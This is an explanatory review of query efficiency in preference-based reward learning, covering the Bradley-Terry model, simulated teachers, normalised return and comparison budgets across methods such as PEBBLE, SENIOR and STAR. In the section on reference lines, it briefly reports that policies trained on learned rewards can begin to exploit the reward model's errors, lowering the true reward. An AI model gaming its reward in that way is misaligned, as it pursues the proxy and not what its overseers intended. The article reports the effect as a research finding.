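# Query efficiency in preference-based reward learning: how performance changes with the number of comparisons

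## How is a reward learned from comparisons, and how is query efficiency measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function scores the result with a number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) found that when people compared two stunt flights by a small drone, hand-written rewards agreed with their judgement only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

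In preference-based reward learning, a labeller, who may be a person or a program, chooses the better of two examples of behaviour. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from many such comparisons to give higher total reward to the behaviour the labeller preferred, and the agent then trains on the reward model's output. Developers of language models use the same idea under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as building on the older preference-based work.

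Query efficiency is how good a policy a method learns from a given number of comparisons. One method is more query-efficient than another if it learns an equally good policy from fewer comparisons. This matters because labelling comparisons takes time and money.

### The training loop

Most current methods follow a procedure that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled up to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An agent with an untrained policy acts in its environment while the software records it. The software cuts segments from the recordings, in their case clips of one to two seconds, and shows the labeller two of them. The labeller picks one, marks them as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the software discards the pair. The reward model trains on all the stored answers, and the policy trains on the rewards that the model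 assigns. The cycle then repeats with new segments from the improved policy. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, labelling and reward model training at the same time. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes a simpler procedure that alternates between training the agent and training the reward model.

A store of N segments contains N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so a thousand segments make 499,500 pairs, and the labeller sees only a small fraction of them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) explains that methods work to a query budget because labelling every pair is infeasible. Experimenters usually fix the total number of comparisons in advance and collect them in batches during training.

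### From preferences to a reward

The step from "this clip is better" to a numerical reward rests on an assumption about how labellers choose, the Bradley-Terry model. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ stand for the rewards that the reward model assigns to clips A and B, each summed over all the steps of the clip. The model takes the probability that the labeller prefers A to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

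Suppose the summed rewards are 3 and 2. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, so the probability is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. The right-hand form depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

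Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers as well as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. Write y = 1 if the labeller chose A, y = 0 if the labeller chose B, and y = ½ for a tie; then, summing over all the comparisons in the database,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

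In the example, the comparison adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss if the labeller chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chooses B. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two sums after a choice of A and by narrowing or reversing it after a choice of B. The correction is larger for B because that answer was further from the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numbers, applied to reward differences.

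The formula only approximates how real labellers behave. It implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

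Comparisons also don't fully determine the reward. When two clips are the same length, adding the same amount to the reward of every step raises both sums equally, so no prediction changes. If the labeller always picks the clip with the higher true total, doubling every true reward would not change any answers either. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the learned reward as one member of a class of functions that no comparison could distinguish. Closeness to the true reward values is thus a poor measure of a method, so researchers score the policy instead.

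### Performance against the number of comparisons

The main measure of query efficiency is a curve of the finished policy's performance against the query budget. Performance is measured by the true reward, which is known to the experimenter but hidden from the learner. Each point on the curve requires at least one complete training run with that budget, and preferably several, because runs with identical settings can produce quite different results.

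*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves for two tasks with a simulated robot arm, using budgets of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons. On the task of turning a door lock, its method reached nearly 100% success with 250 comparisons, while rival methods needed 1,000 or more. The paper concludes that its method is at least four times as query-efficient. This is a horizontal reading of the curves, which compares the budgets needed to reach a given performance. A vertical reading compares performance at a given budget. Where the curves are nearly flat, a gain of two percentage points may correspond to a fourfold saving in comparisons, so a large saving factor need not mean a much better policy.

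The unit on the horizontal axis also needs care, because queries can differ in how many clips or images the labeller assesses. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tests methods that learn from ratings of single clips against methods that learn from comparisons, with the same query budget for both. Each comparison involves two clips, so the labeller assesses twice as many clips for the comparison methods. Katkuri and colleagues have the labeller rank up to five images in one query, and a ranking of five contains ten pairwise judgements.

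Papers more often plot performance against the agent's steps in the environment, with the comparison budget held fixed. This curve shows how fast the policy learns, but a reader can easily mistake it for evidence about query efficiency. In the experiments of Ni and colleagues, the settings for the window-closing task allowed 250 comparisons, five at a time, every 5,000 steps. Labelling therefore ended roughly a quarter of the way through a run of one million steps. Yet the success rate of one version of their method rose from 88% at 500,000 steps to 98% at the end, with no new labels. A flat learning curve also doesn't show whether a larger budget would have raised it. Authors add to the confusion by using "sample efficiency" for both environment steps and comparisons. For example, Nabail and colleagues prove a guarantee about how fast their method learns, measured in episodes in the environment,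 not comparisons.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can substitute for true performance and requires no policy training. It is the share of comparisons kept out of training on which the model ranks the two sides as the labeller did. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, plotted this accuracy against the number of comparisons on artificial data. Their method, which also uses the labeller's response time to estimate how strong a preference is, matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data. They also tested whether the gain carried over to policies, in four control tasks with 5,000 comparisons each. With their method, reward models were generally more accurate and policies generally better, but the differences often fell within the margin of error.

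There is firmer evidence that a more accurate reward model can be less useful for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave almost the same score to all the responses that a 2.8-billion-parameter language model was likely to produce. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models, the best of which ranked only 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. Training reinforces responses that score above the others, so it changes the language model slowly when the scores hardly differ. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) similarly reports that two reward models of different sizes predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one trained clearly better policies. Held-out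 accuracy is a helpful diagnostic, but supporting a claim about query efficiency requires measuring the policy's true performance.

### Simulated teachers and normalised return

When humans label the comparisons, the true reward isn't available for scoring the policy. Researchers therefore take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and have a program, called a simulated teacher, use it to answer the comparisons. The simplest version, a perfect teacher, adds up the true reward over each clip and always picks the higher total. Lee and colleagues also define a noisy version, which chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards multiplied by a constant β. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at β = 1 it picks the better clip in the running example 73% of the time, and at β = 5 it does so more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit,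 it approaches the perfect teacher. Their benchmark also includes teachers that imitate several other human failings.

The other reason to use a program is that it answers at once. The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average query. At four seconds each, people would need about 74 hours to answer the queries for a single task across the four budgets that Ni and colleagues used, with five runs per budget and seven methods.

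The perfect simulated teacher judges by exactly the kind of sum that the reward model is trained to recover, but a person may care about something that no such sum contains. Given the 60.7% agreement in the drone experiments, a curve drawn with a simulated teacher on that task would show how quickly a method recovers the hand-written reward, which differs noticeably from what the human judge wanted. Some experiments fall between using a simulated teacher and using a human one. Katkuri and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that processes images as well as text, rank pictures of a robot arm at work, and scored the policy by whether the arm completed the task.

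Since reward scales differ from task to task, Lee and colleagues divide by what the same kind of training achieves when the agent sees the true reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the policy trained on comparisons}}{\text{average true return of the policy trained on the true reward}}$$

Merk and colleagues report results for a simulated two-legged walker with 1,000 comparisons. The policy trained on the true reward scored 930.7. A standard preference-based method scored 719.0, a normalised return of 0.77, and their own method scored 815.1, or 0.88. For robot-arm tasks, researchers commonly report the share of successful attempts instead.

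The ratio treats a return of zero as the floor, although an untrained policy may already earn some reward. It also loses its meaning on tasks where all rewards are penalties, because returns are negative. A poorly tuned or short training run on the true reward lowers the denominator, which makes every preference-based method look better.

### What saturation means

Papers describe performance as saturating in very different situations. In some, performance rises until it matches the result of training on the true reward, at a normalised return of about 1. More comparisons can then do little to improve performance by this measure. Katkuri and colleagues report such a case on a drawer-opening task, where the learned reward matched the run trained on the true reward.

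A curve may also plateau, meaning that it levels off well below that line, say at 0.7, even as the budget grows. The agent did better when trained on the true reward, so something other than the number of labels limits the policy, and more labels of the same kind will not help.

The gains may also shrink without ever ending. For example, the shortfall from the true-reward result might halve each time the number of comparisons quadruples, from 20% at 100 comparisons to 10% at 400, 5% at 1,600 and 2.5% at 6,400. At some point the next improvement would cost more than it is worth, and that point depends on the price of a label.

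These cases can look the same over a narrow range of budgets. On the imagined curve, doubling the budget from 1,600 to 3,200 comparisons would gain about 1.5 percentage points. In the walker experiment of Merk and colleagues, the standard deviation across three runs of their method was nearly 5% of the true-reward score, so noise would have hidden a gain of that size. To tell a true plateau from slow improvement, an experimenter needs budgets that grow by multiples, enough runs at each budget, and the true-reward result on the same plot.

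### A reference line, not a ceiling

The result of training on the true reward shows what one algorithm achieved in one length of training, and the best possible policy may do better. On the walker task, the true-reward policy earned about 70 points less than the simulator's maximum return of 1,000. Ni and colleagues call this result an "upper-performance limit", which is too strong.

A learned reward can be easier to train on than the true reward, for instance because it gives credit for steps that usually lead to success, while the true reward gives none until later. Christiano and colleagues suspected this was why their simulated robots did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one. Razin and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, using a separate large reward model as the true reward. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training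 on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With all rewards on a common scale, the learned ones varied more across the language model's likely responses, with a variance of up to 0.63 against 0.26 for the true reward. The advantage faded with longer training. Under the learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors. A normalised return above 1 therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, though it may depend on when the experimenter stopped both runs.

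## How many comparisons have robot-control and game tasks needed?

The earliest figures for neural-network reward models come from Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot walk. A perfect simulated teacher answered 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, with five runs at each budget. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched the true-reward result on all eight tasks, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. Performance therefore levelled off at around 700 comparisons, at a normalised return of about 1. However, each true reward was a simple second-degree polynomial in the reward model's inputs, and the researchers noted that a simpler approach would have been enough for these tasks alone.

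### Atari games and human labellers

Atari games took several thousand comparisons. The reward model's input was screen images with the score blacked out. With 3,300 simulated answers, policies matched or came close to the performance of policies trained on the true reward in two of the seven games, BeamRider and Pong. (One sentence in the paper gives the simulated budgets for the games as 350, 700 and 1,400, which looks like an error carried over from the robot tasks.) On Seaquest and Qbert, the policies got near that level more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, though the Breakout score rose from 20 to 50 with enough labels.

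People also answered comparisons for these tasks, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game. Most were contractors who didn't know the algorithm. On the robot tasks, a human answer was typically between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On most games, 5,500 human answers worked as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling may explain the gap.

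Human answers sometimes worked better. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but people favoured any progress towards passing one. On the four-legged robot task, the instructions told labellers to prefer a robot standing upright, which was a useful hint. All these ratios are rough because each human-labelled curve is a single run.

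The researchers also taught behaviours that had no true reward function to score against, so the evidence for these is video. They labelled 900 comparisons in less than an hour to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

At US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns. Later researchers still tried to reduce the number of labels, often by giving the agent another source of information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), an early example, combined comparisons with demonstrations by expert players. Without using the games' own rewards,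 its agents beat pure imitation on seven of nine games and exceeded human performance on two.

### Exploring first and reusing old experience

The 2017 agents were designed to learn only from their current policy's recent behaviour, because the reward model keeps changing during training and rewards stored earlier go out of date. As a result, the agents needed far more experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) removed the restriction to recent behaviour and became the standard baseline for later work.

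PEBBLE stores all the agent's past steps and trains on them repeatedly, using a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. Whenever new answers change the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step, so each answer can improve what the agent learns from its whole history.

The method also adds a period of exploration before the first comparison. A new agent moves at random, so its clips show little that a labeller could judge. For its first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states:

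$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, a list of numbers such as joint positions and speeds, and $s_t^k$ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. The further away that neighbour is, the more unusual the state and the higher the reward.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks with 400, 700 and 1,400 comparisons, and ten runs each. With 1,400 comparisons, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method, tested with 1,400 and 2,100 comparisons, did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also uses a more efficient learning algorithm, so it is important to compare each method with its own true-reward result. On the four-legged walking task, recalculating old rewards improved performance greatly, and exploration improved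 it further.

Robot-arm tasks appeared to need many more comparisons. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks such as opening doors and drawers, PEBBLE's budget was 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for four tasks, 25,000 for opening a drawer, and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE matched the result of training on the true reward on all six tasks, but fewer comparisons might also have been enough.

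The researchers then taught a backflip with 50 comparisons that they labelled themselves, whereas the 2017 paper used 900. These counts are only loosely comparable, because the labellers in both studies had invented the method they were testing, nobody scored the backflips numerically, and the 2017 paper does not report trying fewer comparisons.

### The same method with a smaller budget

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks at two budgets, one twice the other. They also tested an addition called RUNE, which keeps the agent exploring after the comparisons begin. PEBBLE trains three reward models from different random starting points and averages their outputs. RUNE adds a bonus where they disagree:

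$$r_t = \text{mean of the three rewards} + \beta_t \times \text{their standard deviation}$$

The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks during training, so the agent gradually turns from exploring to doing the task.

Halving the number of comparisons lowered the average success rate by seven percentage points with PEBBLE and two with RUNE, so on most of these tasks the extra comparisons made little difference. The largest drop was on closing a door, where PEBBLE fell from 100% with 1,000 comparisons to 80% with 500, while RUNE stayed at 100%. The 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points across five runs, which matches four runs at 100% and one at 0%, so RUNE's advantage on this task comes from a single failed PEBBLE run.

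The baseline results are more surprising than the gains from RUNE. Plain PEBBLE opened the drawer 94% of the time with 5,000 comparisons, a fifth of the smaller budget in the original experiments. One likely reason is that the clips were longer. Lee and colleagues used 10-step clips on Meta-World, whereas Liang and colleagues list 50-step clips, so each comparison covered five times as much behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Part of the apparent progress on Meta-World may therefore come from using longer clips.

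### Learning from other tasks first

Hejna and Sadigh (2022) achieved a much larger reduction in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* by training the reward model on ten other Meta-World tasks before collecting any comparisons on the new one. This training searches for starting weights that need only a few small adjustments to produce an accurate reward model for a new task. After each batch of answers, the software returns to those starting weights and adapts them again using all the answers so far.

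The budgets for six new tasks were 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping. The policies matched the true-reward result on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE needed about 20 times as many comparisons to do as well. When Hejna and Sadigh halved their own budgets, performance stayed nearly the same on three tasks, including closing the window, which used 100 comparisons.

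The saving depends on which PEBBLE results serve as the baseline. Liang and colleagues got 94% success from PEBBLE with 5,000 comparisons on opening the drawer and 1,000 on closing the window. Compared with those results, the saving is about fivefold. In another test by Hejna and Sadigh, a two-legged robot learned to run at a set speed from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE fell well short with 1,000. But they ran PEBBLE without its exploration phase, which they acknowledge helps on running and walking tasks.

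The method also used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten earlier tasks, or 1.5 million in all. A program generated them from known reward functions, so they took no human time. At four seconds per comparison, people would have needed more than 1,600 hours.

Each task needed so few new comparisons that one person could answer them all. One expert gave 64 answers for closing the window and 100 for closing the door, with two runs per method. PEBBLE failed completely on the window but made some progress on the door, which the arm can shut by slamming into it. In a separate test, four people each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a point. All four got better results with the pre-trained reward model than with PEBBLE. Performance began to decline when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time.

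### Budgets in the low hundreds

More recent methods work with similar numbers of comparisons without data from other tasks. SENIOR, developed by Ni and colleagues, selects pairs of clips that show clear movement in different directions. It also rewards the agent for visiting places that appear often in the labelled clips but that it has rarely explored. With 250 comparisons on four Meta-World tasks and 1,000 on two, the better version of SENIOR averaged 97% success, against 53% for PEBBLE.

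As the budget rose from 150 to 1,000 comparisons on the door-lock and window-opening tasks, SENIOR improved steadily, but some rival methods did not always do so. Ni and colleagues attribute this to "noise feedback" from the rivals' choice of questions. But the simulated teacher always answered correctly, so the extra labels cannot have been wrong. They may have been uninformative, but chance could also produce such dips, since there were only five runs per budget and success rates varied widely between runs.

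Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), addressed a problem that small budgets make worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on a comparison keeps falling as the reward gap between the two clips widens. With few comparisons, the reward model can fit them all and still keep widening the gaps, which makes it overconfident. STAR treats each answer as slightly uncertain. If it gives the chosen clip a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a finite gap:

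$$R_A - R_B = \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap is about 4.6 with ε = 0.01 and about 2.2 with ε = 0.1. Tasks with few comparisons did best with a larger ε, which suggests overconfidence becomes less of a problem as labels accumulate. STAR also discourages the policy from relying on actions that are poorly represented in the stored experience.

With 100 comparisons, removing both changes from STAR cut its success rate on opening a window from 65% to 10%, and its return on a running task from 713.5 to 491.5. On the Meta-World tasks, STAR's average score was 1.00 relative to soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, but it succeeded only 65% of the time at opening the window and 81% at sweeping. On a walking task, all the methods Bai and colleagues tested kept improving as the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 1,000. People also taught simulated robots four new behaviours,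 including another backflip, with 50 comparisons each.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a rough reward function and use comparisons only to correct it:

$$\text{reward} = \text{rough guess} + \text{learned correction}$$

The guess can be a simple formula, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object, or it can come from demonstrations or code written by a language model. In door-unlocking and button-pressing tasks, agents trained on the guess alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with the correction reached 100%. The method still reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of the guess. The correction network receives the guess as an input, so it can learn that low values are good.

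The usual schedule was 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over a full run. When Cao and colleagues cut this to five at a time, about 500 in total, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. Their method stayed at 85% or above when given a guess written by hand or by a language model.

They also ran a test with five volunteers, who labelled 400 comparisons per run on a window-opening task. The policies learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE's. However, the screen showed the volunteers each clip's cumulative reward as a reference. If this was the true reward, they had information that would not exist for a task without a reward function.

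### Where the curves flatten

The table groups the main results by task. The teacher is simulated unless marked otherwise in the second column. Percentages are success rates, and "parity" means roughly the same performance as training on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robots | 700 | Christiano and colleagues | Near parity |
| Eight simulated robots | 700, human | Christiano and colleagues | Usually slightly below simulated labels |
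| BeamRider and Pong | 3,300 | Christiano and colleagues | Parity or close |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500, human | Christiano and colleagues | Often similar to 3,300 simulated labels |
| Backflip | 900, human | Christiano and colleagues | Learned, judged by eye |
| Backflip | 50, human | PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Learned, judged by eye |
| Backflip | 50, human | STAR, Bai and colleagues | Learned, judged by eye |
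| Three walking and running tasks | 1,400 | PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Parity |
| Open drawer | 25,000 and 50,000 | PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Parity |
| Open drawer | 5,000 / 10,000 | PEBBLE, Liang and colleagues | 94% / 98% |
| Open drawer | 1,000 | Pre-trained, Hejna and Sadigh | Parity |
| Close window | 250 | PEBBLE, Ni and colleagues | 60% |
| Close window | 500 / 1,000 | PEBBLE, Liang and colleagues | 86% / 94% |
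| Close window | 250 | SENIOR, Ni and colleagues | 100% |
| Close window | 200 | Pre-trained, Hejna and Sadigh | Parity |
| Open door | 1,000 | PEBBLE, Ni and colleagues | 60% |
| Open door | 2,000 / 4,000 | PEBBLE, Liang and colleagues | 90% / 100% |
| Open door | 1,000 | SENIOR, Ni and colleagues | 100% |
| Unlock door | 1,000 | PEBBLE, Ni and colleagues | 52% |
| Unlock door | 2,500 / 5,000 | PEBBLE, Liang and colleagues | 64% / 66% |
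| Unlock door | 1,000 | SENIOR, Ni and colleagues | 96% |
| Sweep into hole | 5,000 / 10,000 | RUNE, Liang and colleagues | 90% / 100% |
| Sweep into hole | 4,000 | STAR, Bai and colleagues | 81% |
| Sweep into hole | 2,500 | Pre-trained, Hejna and Sadigh | Parity |
| Open window | 100 | STAR, Bai and colleagues | 65% |
| Open window | 250 | SENIOR, Ni and colleagues | 90% |
| Open window | 400, human | Rough guess plus correction, Cao and colleagues | Better than PEBBLE |

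Results from two papers give a rough curve for PEBBLE on three Meta-World tasks, though the papers' settings differ somewhat and each point averages only five runs. On closing a window, PEBBLE's success rate rises from 60% at 250 comparisons to 94% at 1,000. Opening a door takes about four times as many comparisons for a similar rise, from 60% at 1,000 to 100% at 4,000. On unlocking a door, PEBBLE seems to level off, rising from 52% at 1,000 comparisons to 64% at 2,500 and only 66% at 5,000. SENIOR reached 96% on that task with 1,000 comparisons, so PEBBLE is unlikely to be limited there by a shortage of labels.

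The number of comparisons at which performance levels off varies at least as much between methods as between tasks. On the window-closing task, PEBBLE was still improving between 500 and 1,000 comparisons, while the pre-trained reward model did nearly as well with 100 as with 200. An estimate of how many comparisons a task needs therefore means little unless it specifies the method, the clip length and any other information the agent received.

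The need for that other information also limits where the savings apply. Pre-training requires related tasks for which someone can already produce labels, and the correction method requires a usable first guess. Both methods suit a robot arm learning to open another kind of door, but a new behaviour such as a backflip may lack both related tasks and a first guess. PEBBLE and STAR need only extra computing and simulated experience, so their savings carry over more easily to such behaviours. However, the evidence for those behaviours is a few demonstrations with 50 to 200 labels each and no numerical score.

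## Why does each further comparison tend to help less?

Much of the flattening in these curves would occur with any method, because a comparison has only two possible answers and so carries at most one bit of information. Ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate reward functions. An answer carries a full bit only if both outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand and the labeller makes no mistakes. If the labeller picks the better clip 73% of the time, as in the earlier example, an answer carries at most 0.16 bits about which clip is better.

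### Learning a single number

Suppose a robot can walk at any speed from 0 to 1 metre per second. The labeller has an ideal speed t in mind and prefers whichever of two clips shows a speed closer to it. Then t is above the midpoint of the two speeds if the labeller prefers the faster clip, and below it if they prefer the slower one.

If the labeller never errs, the software can always place the midpoint in the middle of the remaining range. Each answer then halves the range, so after n answers its width is 2⁻ⁿ.

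If the software instead picks midpoints at random, a question helps only when its midpoint falls inside the remaining range, which happens less often as the range shrinks. Once the range is down to 2% of its original width, the software could predict the answers to 49 of every 50 questions without asking them. The width therefore shrinks only as about 2/n, where n is the number of questions asked.

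Real labellers also make mistakes, and under the Bradley-Terry model they make more of them on close calls. Let m be the midpoint, and suppose that

$$P(\text{labeller prefers the faster clip}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(t-m)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model for a reward that falls with the square of the distance from t, when the two speeds are always the same distance apart. If their midpoint is 0.1 below the ideal, the labeller picks the faster clip 73% of the time. If the midpoint is exactly at the ideal, the labeller is equally likely to pick either clip. The smallest possible standard error from n such answers is about 0.2/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many answers.

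| Labeller | Midpoints | Remaining uncertainty | Answers needed to reach 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Well chosen | 2⁻ⁿ | 9 |
| Never errs | Random | about 2/n | 1,000 |
| Bradley-Terry | Well chosen | about 0.2/√n | 10,000 |
| Bradley-Terry | Random | about 0.32/√n | 25,000 |

The table gives uncertainty as the width of the remaining range for the labeller who never errs and as the standard error for the Bradley-Terry labeller, so the two labellers can be compared only roughly.

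Choosing questions well cuts the number of answers needed about a hundredfold with the perfect labeller, but only by a factor of 2.5 with the Bradley-Terry labeller. Repeatedly halving the range means asking about midpoints ever closer to the ideal, where a Bradley-Terry labeller does little better than guess. If the labeller erred at the same rate on every question, the software could repeat each question and take the majority answer, and the error in the estimated ideal would still fall almost exponentially. Experiments with a perfect simulated labeller may therefore overstate how many answers careful question selection would save with people.

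Each further answer helps less in every row of the table. Even with repeated halving, the tenth answer removes only 1/1,024 of the original range. With well-chosen midpoints and a Bradley-Terry labeller, the first 100 answers reduce the error to 0.02, and the next 100 reduce it only to 0.014.

### Rewards with many features

A real reward usually weighs several things at once. A common simplification is a linear reward, a weighted sum of d features such as speed, energy use and uprightness:

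$$r = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d$$

The learner knows the features φ and has to estimate the weights θ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the usual method of fitting the weights to n Bradley-Terry comparisons. Apart from a small extra term for weights that the data leave undetermined, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

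$$\text{error} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

The error is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap across the pairs in the data. C is an unspecified constant, and γ depends on how large the rewards can get. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed for the same guarantee, and each halving of the error bound takes four times as many comparisons.

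This guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that the labeller saw. To extend it to the policy, Zhu and colleagues multiply the bound by a coverage factor, which is large if the best policy's behaviour differs from a reference point in ways that the compared clips rarely differed from each other. For example, if both clips in every pair show the robot at the same height, no number of comparisons will reveal how much the labeller values jumping. If the clips typically differ in height by 0.1 instead of 1, the factor for that feature is ten times larger, and the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

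The guarantee also requires a cautious learner, which picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all rewards that fit the data. Without this caution, more data may not help. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which an ordinary learner has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however many comparisons it gets, while the cautious learner's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. The ordinary learner can go wrong when an option appears in only one comparison and wins by luck. That option's estimated reward is then too high, and comparisons between other options never correct it.

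The researchers also prove that when coverage is limited but adequate, no method can guarantee that the shortfall shrinks faster than √(d/n) on every problem. This limit describes the worst case, and many problems are easier.

### Why the policy can stop improving first

A policy depends only on which behaviour ranks highest. Suppose a robot can walk, trot or run, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 4. A reward model that gives them 0, 3 and 3.5 is inaccurate but leads to the same policy as the true reward. Further comparisons may correct the gap between walking and trotting, but the robot will still run.

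When the choice is continuous, small errors in the learned reward have little effect on the reward obtained. In the speed example, the lost reward grows with the square of the distance from the ideal speed. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error in speed and so cuts the lost reward to a quarter. After 100 well-chosen comparisons, the typical error is 0.02 metres per second, which loses 0.04% as much reward as an error of 1 metre per second. The estimate of t keeps improving long after the gain in reward becomes too small to measure.

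On a fixed problem with a clear gap between the best option and the next, the chance of choosing wrongly can fall exponentially as the number of comparisons, n, increases. This is consistent with the √(d/n) limit, which applies to the hardest problem for each n. As n grows, the options in that hardest problem get so close together that n comparisons can barely separate them.

Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments fit this account. Under the square-root rule, going from 700 to 1,400 comparisons would reduce the reward model's error by 29%, but their policies improved only slightly.

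A policy also doesn't need accurate rewards for situations it never reaches. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, contrast learning a good policy with learning a compatible reward, which reproduces the labeller's preferences between all possible pairs of trajectories (complete records of an episode). They note that learning a compatible reward tends to take more queries, but the reward is more likely to remain useful if the environment changes or another agent has to learn from it.

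### Choosing between two policies by majority vote

The number of comparisons needed to choose between two policies depends on how often the better one wins. Suppose a labeller repeatedly compares a clip from each policy, the better policy wins each comparison with probability p, and the software keeps the policy with more wins. After n comparisons, the share of wins has an average of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The vote is right about 95% of the time if p lies 1.645 standard deviations above one half, which gives

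$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\; p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

The table also shows the reward difference that would produce each win rate under the Bradley-Terry model if each policy produced the same clip every time.

| Better policy wins | Difference in reward | Comparisons for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 14 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 65 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 270 |

In the first case, 14 comparisons secure a gain of 0.85, while in the last, 270 comparisons secure a gain of only 0.20, about eighty times less per comparison. This matters during training because successive versions of a policy usually become more alike, so each improvement is smaller and harder to detect.

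Returns also diminish when every comparison is between the same two policies. If the better policy wins 70% of comparisons, 14 comparisons leave a 5% chance of choosing the worse one. Another 14 reduce that chance to about 1%, so any further comparisons can lower it by only about one more percentage point.

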